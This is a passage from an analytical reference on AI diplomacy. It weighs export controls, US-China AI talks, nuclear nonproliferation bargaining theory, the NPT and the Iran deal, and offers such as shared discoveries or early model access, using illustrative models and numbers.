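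The uncertainty is about the next models. The draft restricts some transfers of the technology and leaves use over the internet unrestricted, but third states have seen how quickly a supplier can end access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

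The simplified licence for open-source exports may be a formality that changes little, but it would still let the ministry refuse an export. The effect of a refusal would depend on who else publishes models. If China's best models stopped appearing, third states could turn to American ones. On Raschka's December count, that would raise the wait from about three months to six, which would lower the inducement for ten years of abstention only from 61 to 58.

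If both countries stopped, however, and a third state then expected to wait five years, it would need only 24. An incumbent therefore needs the other major supplier's cooperation to take away other countries' expectation of getting a capability. Even then, a single developer elsewhere that kept publishing at the frontier would undo much of the effect.

Washington would have to change its own rules to keep a promise to hold back dangerous open-weight models. As of August it had no legal means of controlling published weights, according to Cheung and Wang. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. China could keep the same promise more easily, because the ministry could refuse licences under its catalogue.

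Doubt about supply can also make promised end dates more valuable. Under a supply restriction, an offer to release a capability after one year is worth less than 1 to a state that expects diffusion within about six months. If the state comes to see a 30 percent chance that open releases stop and diffusion takes five years on average, the same offer is worth about 8, nearly all of it as insurance against that case. A supplier that tightens its controls therefore makes the other incumbents' promises worth more, whether or not it intends to.

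### Talks between a leader and a follower

While China was drafting its controls, it was also negotiating with the United States over AI. On 24 September, the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Those consultations also cover tariffs, which makes them the kind of setting McGuire had advised against.

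During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two sides agreed to the separate dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their announcements side by side. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council calls it AI and promises the exchange "in" November. The wording is otherwise almost the same. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits.

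Trump has rejected cooperating with China on AI while the United States is ahead. On 26 September he dismissed calls to slow AI down because the United States was "leading China by a lot", and said of working with China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

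A Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the intergovernmental dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called on the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the same gathering that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Neither Xi's appeal nor the announcement of the dialogue mentions China being behind. McGuire's explanation that Beijing wants talks to obtain technology is a former American official's interpretation of Chinese behaviour.

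Bessent tried to combine the two positions. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue would let the two sides compare methods of testing models before release and alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He added that the agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations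 had nothing to do with competition.

Each side gives up little by making these commitments, whether it is ahead or behind, because comparing tests does not close the gap and a hotline is useful to both. Trump and Xi could take up harder subjects when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but their tariff deal is still unfinished and their trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip curbs to strain relations as well.

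Trump's stated reason for holding back is also a problem for McGuire's strategy, which makes the laggard more willing to accept limits but gives the leader less reason to offer them. In the race model described earlier, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning needed a concession of at least 0.08. If tighter controls raise that chance to 90 percent, the race is worth 1.215 to the leader, and the minimum concession rises to 0.215. The laggard would still gain by conceding that much, since it would keep 0.785 and could expect only 0.135 from the race. A longer lead therefore need not prevent a deal, and it would get the leader better terms if its government were willing to propose them.

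## What do nuclear negotiations show about leverage and end dates?

No AI treaty exists to check these calculations against, but governments have bargained for sixty years over nuclear weapons, which they also expected to spread. In 1975 the CIA reviewed how American allies had used their nuclear programmes to win concessions from Washington, and predicted that more states would "exploit their threshold positions". Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, thinks the CIA was right, and lists Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia among the states that later tried to do so.

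The main theories of nuclear bargaining give reasons to doubt that a follower that gets closer to the capability can always ask for more, as it can in the joining condition.

### Paying a state not to build

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of Spaniel's *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), explains why a state that receives concessions for not building a bomb might still not build one after accepting them. Building is expensive, and the concessions arrive every year and stop if the state starts building.

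Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an incumbent and a follower divide benefits worth 100 a year. The follower would get 30 without nuclear weapons and 60 with them, and building them would cost it the equivalent of 10 a year. Building would therefore leave it with a net 50, so it does better by accepting any share above that. The incumbent would rather concede a little over 50 than face a nuclear-armed rival and concede 60. Both can gain from a deal because it saves the 10 a year that the weapons would cost.

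This works only if the cost of building falls in a middle range. If building cost 35 a year, the follower would not bother to build, and the incumbent could keep offering 30. If it cost almost nothing, the follower would want nearly 60 and the incumbent would save almost nothing by paying, so even a small doubt that the follower would keep its word could prevent a deal. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post on an early version of the model, concludes that a state profits from its nuclear option when the cost is bearable but unattractive. CISAC's *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, the summary of a talk Spaniel gave at Stanford, adds that a state can sometimes gain by making its own option more expensive.

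The threat of attack matters too. Suppose war would leave the incumbent with 35 a year. It would tolerate a nuclear follower that takes 60, because it would still have 40. But if the bomb would let the follower take 70, the incumbent would be left with only 30, so it would attack as soon as construction began. The follower foresees this, does not build, and goes on getting 30. With these numbers, the follower gets less from the option to build a very powerful weapon than from the option to build a moderately powerful one. The model assumes that the incumbent can see construction begin.

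Spaniel's main evidence for deals is that many states able to develop nuclear weapons never did. *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (2019), the book's opening chapter, estimates that more than five times as many states could have developed them as did, and credits agreements with the difference. The blog post names Libya, South Korea and Australia as states that accepted such deals. But the gap alone is weak evidence, because in Spaniel's model a state also abstains without any concession if it fears an attack or finds the bomb too expensive. The blog's author finds the cases persuasive but does not think deals are the most important reason so few states went nuclear.

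### Deals that come early or late

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2018), in *Give peace a (second) chance*, argue that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one, because the gain from a deal is the conflict it prevents. If the incumbent would tolerate the follower's bomb, it has no reason to offer concessions.

Research on nuclear negotiations finds that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and least likely in between. This probably depends on what the incumbent can threaten. Sanctions are enough to enforce a deal with a state that has barely started, and the incumbent can credibly threaten immediate war against a state that is almost there. A state halfway along may have too much to gain for sanctions to deter it, but still be too far from a bomb for a threat of war to be credible.

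The incumbent must offer more for a late deal, even though the punishment for breaking one is harsher. A state that expects this better offer will therefore refuse an early deal and continue its weapons program. The joining condition gave a similar result, since the follower required more to join as its wait shrank. Bas and Coe report that the historical record of nuclear deals supports their predictions.

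Waiting is dangerous, however. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model an incumbent that can see a rival's nuclear programme only imperfectly. Without a deal, the incumbent monitors the programme and attacks when the bomb seems imminent. The programme advances at random times, and the incumbent also finds out at random times, so the rival may get the bomb by surprise.

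In an earlier model, from *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Bas and Coe give a state a fixed chance of acquiring a new weapon in each period, much like the random diffusion used in this reference. They find that if one side already has the weapon, war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. They suggest that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s partly because it expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did. An American intelligence report in 1949 put the most likely date at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb a few months after the report circulated.

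### The problem of being believed

Tristan Volpe, who with Jane Vaynman expects the major powers to reach AI milestones together, has also studied how states bargain with their nuclear programmes. To win concessions, a follower has to threaten to build the bomb and also convince the other side that it will refrain if it gets what it wants. In the doctoral dissertation *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), Volpe argues that the threat becomes easier to believe as a programme advances, while the promise becomes harder to believe.

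In this theory, the turning point comes when a state can make fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. Before then, its threat is weak and its programme is easy to stop. In 1975 South Korea tried to bargain with its contract for a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from spent fuel. The United States threatened to reconsider the whole security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the contract.

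A state is in the best bargaining position when it has just learned to make fissile material. It can then offer to stop well short of a bomb, and inspectors would have plenty of warning if it started again. Once it can produce a bomb's worth of material quickly, the other side will want deep cuts, intrusive inspections and a guarantee that they will last.

Volpe also describes how a nuclear programme becomes harder to give up for domestic reasons as it grows. Facilities are expensive to set up but cheap to maintain, staff learn by running them, and each plant makes the others more useful. Scientists, officers and politicians come to depend on the budget. Even a leader who doesn't want a bomb may therefore find it hard to trade the programme away.

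Volpe sorts episodes by the strength of the threat and of the promise. The successes were Italy in the 1960s, West Germany in 1969, Japan in 1972, North Korea in 1994 and Libya in 2003, which all combined a moderate threat with a strong promise. Japan, for instance, linked its nuclear future to the American return of Okinawa. The failures include North Korea in 2006 and Iran in 2009, which had advanced programmes and made weak promises. According to New Books Network's summary, Volpe's 2023 book *Leveraging Latency* tests the argument on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

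This evidence has two problems. First, Volpe classifies North Korea as deadlocked in 1993 and successful in 1994, although it had the same reprocessing plant in both years. The difference was its willingness to promise, and an observer who knows that a deal followed may find it easy to call the promise strong. Second, Volpe counts a case as a success if the follower got concessions, even if its restraint didn't last. The 1994 agreement with North Korea collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Pakistan, another state on Volpe's list, asked for American military aid in exchange for restraint and also acquired nuclear weapons.

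### Does getting closer always help?

| | Source of the gain from a deal | When a deal is most likely | Effect of getting closer to the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | Money the follower does not spend on building | Building is affordable but expensive, and attack is not a credible threat | Cheaper building raises the follower's price, until paying saves the incumbent too little |
| Bas and Coe | Conflict that does not happen | Early or late in the programme | A late deal is more generous, but the state has to get through the middle |
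| Volpe | A weapon that does not spread, if the promise is believable | When the state can first make fissile material | Past that point, each step makes the promise harder to sell |

Volpe's objection applies most directly to the earlier calculations, which assumed that the follower would keep its promise. With the earlier values of 100 to the follower and 150 to the incumbent, a follower two years away needs 45 for a ten-year promise, and the incumbent would pay up to 68. If the follower is one year away, it needs 54, and the incumbent would pay up to 80.

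Suppose the incumbent fully trusts the more distant follower but sees a 30 percent chance that the closer one will take the payment and cheat. The most it will pay the closer follower falls from 80 to 56, and the range of payments both would accept shrinks from 26 to 2. If each deal is struck at the midpoint of its range, the closer follower receives about 55 and the more distant one about 56, although the closer one gives up an extra year of the capability. Once the chance that a follower will cheat exceeds a third, no deal with it is possible at either distance.

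Bas and Coe can reply that a state close to a bomb risks more by cheating, because the punishment would be war. That risk can make up for a shorter warning time only if the incumbent would really attack. Iran is a good test, because it had very little nuclear capacity when it began negotiating in 2003 and a great deal when it signed in 2015.

### A treaty for a spread that never came

In March 1963 John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear weapons, traces the warning in the magazine Asterisk to a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara wrote that eight more states might have the weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Many others could follow as costs fell by a factor of two to five. Denis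 Healey, later Britain's defence minister, had written in 1960 that every country physically able to make a bomb had so far given in to the temptation.

The American and Soviet drafts of the NPT from August 1967 would have bound the parties for an unlimited time. Italy and West Germany objected most strongly to giving up nuclear weapons for good, because they could not know whether their neighbours would get the bomb, whether NATO would last, or whether the nuclear powers would ever disarm.

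According to Volpe, Italy delayed ratifying the treaty so that it could bargain before giving up its nuclear option, and West Germany gave Moscow a list of concessions it wanted in return for signing. Both ratified only in 1975.

The compromise, in Article X, was that a conference would decide by majority vote 25 years after the treaty entered into force whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. This was weaker than a true sunset because the conference could not choose to let the treaty lapse immediately, and a majority could bind a state that wanted to be free of the treaty. But each state could also withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, so the date mattered less than it would have in a treaty without a withdrawal clause.

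Nuclear weapons did not spread as widely as Kennedy had feared. After India's test in 1974, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea acquired them, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs. Nine states have them today. The Nonproliferation Treaty was initially "more signal than barrier", and Robichaud credits security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions and force, and a growing norm against nuclear weapons with limiting the spread.

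The formula for a sunset on an abstention commitment implies that expecting fast diffusion made the end date more valuable. At the 10 percent discount rate used so far, an end date 25 years away is worth at most 8 out of 100, so governments that fought for one must have discounted the future less. At 3 percent, it is worth about 46 to a state that expects to take ten years on average to be able to build a bomb, and about 30 to one that expects to take fifty. This only partly answers whether the limited term became more or less valuable when the expected spread did not happen.

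Spaniel's estimate of the number of capable states shows that the forecasters were largely right about how many states could build a bomb. They were wrong to assume that those states would build one. The bomb's value to West Germany or Sweden depended heavily on whether their neighbours had one, and few did. The formula takes that value as given, but by 1995 it had fallen for most governments. The limited term was therefore valuable insurance in 1968, but most states no longer needed it by the time they could use it. The treaty may have helped to reduce that need, since each state's restraint gave its neighbours less reason to want a bomb.

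### What the followers got in 1995

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The states without nuclear weapons had a large majority, and they could have kept pressure on the nuclear powers by choosing a short extension. Indonesia and several others proposed rolling periods of 25 years. But more than a hundred states backed a Canadian proposal to make the treaty permanent, and the conference did so without a vote on 11 May.

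In return, the followers got a stronger process for reviewing the treaty and a set of "principles and objectives", an idea proposed by South Africa. The principles and objectives called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests by the end of 1996, early talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. To win over the Arab states, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

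China tested a nuclear weapon three days after the 1995 conference closed, and France announced in June that it would resume testing. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Serious negotiations on fissile material have not started, and the Middle East has no zone free of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia cut their arsenals, but they had begun doing so before the conference.

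The followers had most leverage just before the vote. Once they had made the treaty permanent, they could no longer threaten to let it end, and the nuclear powers could postpone keeping their promises. A contributor to the scholarly forum ISSF doubts that the United States and the Soviet Union ever took their treaty obligations on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament very seriously.

Most followers may not have thought they were making a bad bargain. Many wanted their neighbours bound for good, and a permanent treaty did that whether or not the nuclear powers disarmed. In the terms of the joining condition, they valued the security from others' restraint more than their own freedom. If so, they asked for little in return for permanence because they wanted it too. The American diplomat Adam Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, finds only thin evidence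 that disarmament steps lead to particular nonproliferation outcomes, which suggests that few of these states made their own restraint depend on disarmament.

An AI agreement with a review date would give followers similar leverage at that date. They would do better to ask for things that incumbents can deliver before the vote, such as access or hardware, than for negotiations afterwards.

### The end dates in the Iran deal

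Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002. Over the next thirteen years, Iran's programme grew from a few test machines to about 19,000 installed centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit the programme. The limits took effect in January 2016, and in return the other parties lifted sanctions on Iran's oil and banks. Iran made this abstention commitment when it already had most of what it needed to make a bomb.

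| Provision | Planned end date |
|---|---|
| UN resolution that lets any party to the deal force the return of UN sanctions | October 2025 |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of an old design | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent, a stock of no more than 300 kg, and no enrichment at the underground site at Fordow | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge manufacture | January 2036 |
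| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 |
| Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons | None |

Bombs generally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The Obama administration estimated that Iran had been two to three months from having enough of this material for a bomb, and that the 2015 nuclear deal extended that time to about a year for its first ten years. Barack Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that the time could shrink almost to zero after thirteen to fifteen years.

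Supporters argued that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits on a technology that other NPT parties may use, and that the real choice was therefore between end dates and no deal. This could be true with the invented numbers. A state that is a year from the capability would gain 70 from having sanctions lifted. It would lose 68 by abstaining for fifteen years, so it would sign. It would lose 90 by abstaining permanently, so it would refuse unless someone offered it another 20.

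Critics thought the end dates in the Iran nuclear deal made it worthless. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that the deal would pave Iran's way to the bomb. He argued that Iran could comply, grow richer without sanctions, improve its centrifuges, and then build an enrichment industry of any size with international approval. When Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, he called the end dates unacceptable.

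Part of this dispute is about discounting. With a 10 percent rate and the earlier numbers, fifteen years of abstention is worth 102 to the incumbent and permanent abstention 136, so the deal was worth three quarters as much as a permanent one. But someone who fears a single catastrophe, and thinks it would be just as bad in 2035 as in 2020, gains little from a delay unless something improves in the meantime. Supporters hoped for better relations, a different government in Tehran, or at least the chance to negotiate an extension. Critics expected a stronger Iran with the same aims. The deal did not last long enough to show which side was right.

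### The promise that broke first

The United States left the deal and restored its sanctions even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in July 2019, six and a half years before the cap on centrifuges was due to end and eleven and a half years before the cap on enrichment was. Trump had objected to the end dates, but leaving the deal removed the limits far sooner than the dates would have.

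Iran's concessions were harder to reverse than those of the United States. Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and removed about two thirds of its centrifuges before sanctions relief began. The United States had suspended sanctions, which a new president could restore with a signature. Volpe recommends small reciprocal steps between adversaries, but these help little if one side can cancel its part at any time.

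CNAS (2019) argues that Washington has made its assurances less credible over three decades by punishing Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran even when they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes. HCSS (2025), from a Dutch research institute, goes further, arguing that the nonproliferation system rewards states that build weapons and endangers those that comply. It also cites Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for assurances in 1994. A review in ISSF blames American politics, since presidents are tempted to abandon commitments made by a predecessor from the other party.

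The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal later weakened the United States' leverage. In talks to restore the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran wanted a guarantee that no future president would withdraw, which the Biden administration could not give. Meanwhile, Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and had about 440 kg of it by June 2025. Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month.

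The approaching end date then set off another crisis. The deal allowed any party that accused Iran of serious violations to bring back UN sanctions, but only until October 2025. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks. Without an agreement, they used the power in August, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the sanctions' return and declared the UN resolution over on 18 October. Finke worried that AI developers would spend the final part of a fixed term preparing to race, but in the Iran case the end date pushed the enforcers to act.

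The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By October, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN system, had reported Iran to the Security Council, according to Arms Control Today.

### Which theory does Iran support?

In 2005 Britain, France and Germany wanted Iran to give up enrichment altogether and rejected an Iranian proposal to start with 3,000 centrifuges. Ten years later, six powers accepted more than 5,000 centrifuges. This supports Bas and Coe, since the later deal was more generous and Iran had reason to refuse an earlier one.

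Volpe's argument also holds up fairly well. The dissertation, finished just as the deal was concluded, described Iran as being in a "tough spot" in which an advanced state must make large concessions to be believed. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and centrifuges and accepted unusually close inspection. By then it had also lost years of oil revenue to sanctions, so the better terms of 2015 may not have been worth the wait.

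After the United States withdrew its concessions, Iran expanded its nuclear programme, as Spaniel's model predicts, although it stopped short of a bomb. The attacks of 2025 look like the case Bas and Coe describe, in which a state attacks because a rival's bomb seems imminent. But American intelligence agencies had said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. If they were right, the closeness to a bomb that gave Iran leverage was also enough to bring on an attack.

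### Where the comparison breaks down

Knowledge of how to build a bomb leaked quickly, but most states still had to make their own fissile material, which takes large plants, specialised equipment and years of practice. Volpe notes that Japan took eight years to get its first centrifuge plant running with foreign help, and Iran took seventeen under stricter export controls. Inspectors can also count the material. The IAEA treats 25 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can detect traces of enrichment by wiping surfaces for samples.

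Copied software is harder to track than nuclear material. A state can download an open-weight model in hours and store it on ordinary disks, and the copy leaves no radioactive trace. Libya could hand over its centrifuges and Iran could ship out its uranium, but a state that deletes a model cannot prove that it kept no other copy. Even nuclear accounting can fail when inspectors lose access, as happened with Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025.

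In Volpe's terms, a follower that downloads a model goes almost directly from having no threat to being unable to make a convincing promise. There is almost no favourable stage in between, when it could build the weapon but has visibly not done so. That stage may exist for training, because large clusters of AI chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and stay in one place. A follower that has enough chips to exceed a training ceiling, and keeps them in monitored facilities, resembles a state with an inspected enrichment plant. The nuclear cases are therefore a better guide to ceilings on training than to bans on possessing a model.

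Downloading also removes the saving that Spaniel's deals depend on. An incumbent can offer a follower slightly less than a bomb would bring it because the follower avoids the cost of building one. A follower that skips a free download saves nothing, so the gain from an AI agreement would have to come from somewhere else, such as a danger that both sides fear or a conflict that both want to avoid. If the incumbent would do nothing about the download, Bas and Coe's condition for a deal also fails.

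Bombing an enrichment plant can set a nuclear programme back by years, but bombing a data centre leaves copies of a model's weights elsewhere intact. The attack could still slow a state that needs the data centre's chips to train models or run them in large numbers.

The nuclear record shows that forecasts of diffusion can be badly wrong. The spread that Kennedy feared did not happen because a few dozen governments chose not to build expensive weapons with almost no everyday use. Robichaud points out that AI, by contrast, has widespread civilian uses, and companies, universities and individuals can download it without asking their governments. An incumbent therefore has less reason to hope that AI forecasts will fail in the same way. Government restraint alone would not stop these downloads, but it could matter for the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford and governments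 can find.

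## What can be offered that diffusion does not make worthless?

A follower that expects to download a capability within six months will give up almost nothing in return for a promise to release it in five years. A payment is worth the same however fast AI spreads, but a follower that takes money for its restraint has to trust the incumbent to keep paying.

### Sharing discoveries instead of paying

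Stafford and Trager's preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a race between a leading state and a laggard. In each round, a state can do research at a cost of 1, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting cost. Any other discovery gives a smaller benefit in every later round, which the two states split if both have the discovery.

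The states can avoid the race through a deal in which the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it hands over one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

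In one of their examples, the deal works if the laggard is two discoveries behind, but fails if it is one behind or three or more behind. This reference's own arithmetic, using their values, shows why. A discovery that both states have is worth about 8.6 to each in present value. A laggard with no hope of winning would still make discoveries in 40 percent of rounds, worth 3.4 a round on average, and would lose 1.25 a round to research costs and accidents. Racing therefore gives it about 2.2 a round. Under the deal it receives a discovery in 36 percent of rounds, worth 3.1 a round on average, and has no such losses. The extra 0.9 a round compensates it for giving up the chance to win, but that chance is worth more than 0.9 a round if it is only one discovery behind.

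The leader gains 8.6 by keeping a discovery to itself, but doing so starts a race. Against a distant laggard, the race lowers the leader's payoff by only about 6.4, because the laggard causes accidents and makes discoveries slightly more often than the leader would have shared them. The leader therefore keeps its word only if it also has a real chance of losing the race, and at a gap of three that chance is already too small. If losing lowers its payoff by 1 a round instead of 4, the deal fails at every gap. Higher stakes can make this kind of bargain easier, which Stafford and Trager find surprising.

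According to the public page for *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal if ordinary discoveries are worth little, but no gap prevents a race if they are worth a great deal.

Cash payments often fail in cases where sharing works. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, each discovery the leader makes widens the gap and leaves it with less to fear. Suppose the laggard would give up for good at a gap of ten discoveries, so the leader would stop paying there. At nine, the laggard expects the payments to end soon and does better to start racing while it still can. The leader foresees this and has no reason to pay at eight. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step back to the first payment, so the two never make the deal.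 A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take it and keep racing. Stafford and Trager found that regular payments fail in this way when discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far away. When discoveries are rare, payments can work, sometimes even where sharing does not.

In this model nothing leaks, so the laggard learns only from its own research or the leader's gifts. Leaks would probably make cash more dependable, because they would limit how far the laggard falls behind. In the earlier calculation from Gan's model, a laggard eight months behind that gave up all its own research would slip only to ten months behind. If the gap stops growing there, and the laggard keeps the people and chips it would need to start again, the leader cannot safely stop paying.

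However, leaks would make sharing less valuable. The leader in the model shares its older discoveries, and a follower can increasingly get those for free. If open-weight models match the frontier after four months, an offer of six-month-old technology is worth nothing. The leader would have to share newer work and accept a smaller lead.

### Does sharing speed the spread?

Stafford and Trager read the NPT as a bargain of this kind. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Some countries objected, and in 1958 American intelligence had judged several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. On this reading, the objectors were close enough to a bomb to worry the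 superpowers, but most were far enough away to prefer help with reactors. The historian Dane Swango disagrees, because the United States had not committed to helping the states that signed and was willing to help some that stayed out.

The main objection to such bargains is that the shared technology helps the follower build what it has promised not to. Stafford and Trager cite several studies finding that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. One of these studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that after India's 1974 nuclear test most suppliers began to demand nonproliferation commitments before helping, and that this persuaded some states to join the treaty. The conditions attached to assistance may therefore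 matter more than the assistance itself.

The objection is stronger for AI. A power reactor is not a bomb, but a model that writes good software can also attack software. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, expect any sufficiently capable system to have both military and civilian uses, because almost all modern AI comes from the same family of algorithms. An incumbent that shares methods or weights also has to worry about what the follower's engineers will do with them next.

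In an extension of the model where the leader cannot see the follower's research at all, the deal still sometimes works. A follower that cheats has to fund its own research and risks an accident that would expose it, while one that complies receives the discoveries anyway. Complying is the better choice if the breakthrough is many rounds away or accidents do serious harm.

### Early access

An incumbent can also let a follower use its newest models over the internet while keeping the weights to itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a case for giving all users of advanced AI only this kind of access. The follower learns less than it would from shared discoveries, so the incumbent has less to fear. But the follower also gains little that it could use in a race if the incumbent cut it off, which makes access more like a payment.

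Access to the newest models keeps much of its value under fast diffusion because the incumbent renews it with each new model, while the models available to download are always older. In the invented numbers used so far, a capability is worth 10 a year, of which 6 comes from using it at all and 4 from matching the best. Suppose a follower promises not to build or download restricted models for ten years and gets access to the newest ones in return.

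| What the follower has for ten years | Value today |
|---|---|
| No agreement, and older models to download after 6.5 months | 35 |
| Access to the newest models that it is certain to keep | 63 |
| Access with a 20 percent chance each year of ending for good, while the promise still binds | 32 |
| The same uncertain access, but the promise lapses if access ends | 51 |

If AI models did not spread, a state outside the agreement would have nothing, and guaranteed access would be worth the full 63. If they spread after six and a half months, guaranteed access is still worth 28 more than staying out. But a 20 percent yearly risk of losing access makes signing a bad deal, unless losing access also frees the follower from its promise. The follower could then immediately download older models, which would already be available.

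American policy in 2026 gave other countries good reason to worry about this risk. In early June, the White House issued an executive order under which the US government would get a voluntary preview of certain new models before any "trusted partner" (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). The order to Anthropic to block foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed on 12 June and lasted 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026). The article predicts that Washington will move towards giving different countries different versions of the same systems.

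While that order was in force, the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in Evian and discussed giving a limited number of trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). Access was attractive partly because members could use the models to strengthen their cybersecurity against rivals such as China (The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). There were also fears at the summit that the United States could switch off its allies' AI (Euronews, 2026, *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7*).

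In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The administration reversed the request about two weeks after it became public, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report in The Straits Times. Both interruptions were short, so the permanent loss in the table is harsher than what happened. But Britain is one of America's closest allies, and a country with weaker ties would expect worse treatment.

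The strongest objection to early access is that it might fail when the follower needs it most. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns middle powers that siding with a leader does not guarantee them the best models in a crisis. Dependence also exposes a country's economy and politics to decisions made in Washington or Beijing (Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026)). Governments that want access may also concede too much before they get it. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)).

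In *Cut Off*, the analyst Anton Leicht expects economic and security constraints to keep frontier access scarce. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he argues that middle powers should build data centres quickly, offer the capacity to American AI companies, and demand that any model on sale in the United States also be on sale to them. He thinks they should sign with the companies because a treaty with Washington could collapse over an unrelated quarrel. Companies with data centres abroad would then have their own reasons to resist a cut-off. But those reasons may not be enough, since Anthropic had customers all over the world and still disabled both models after the June order.

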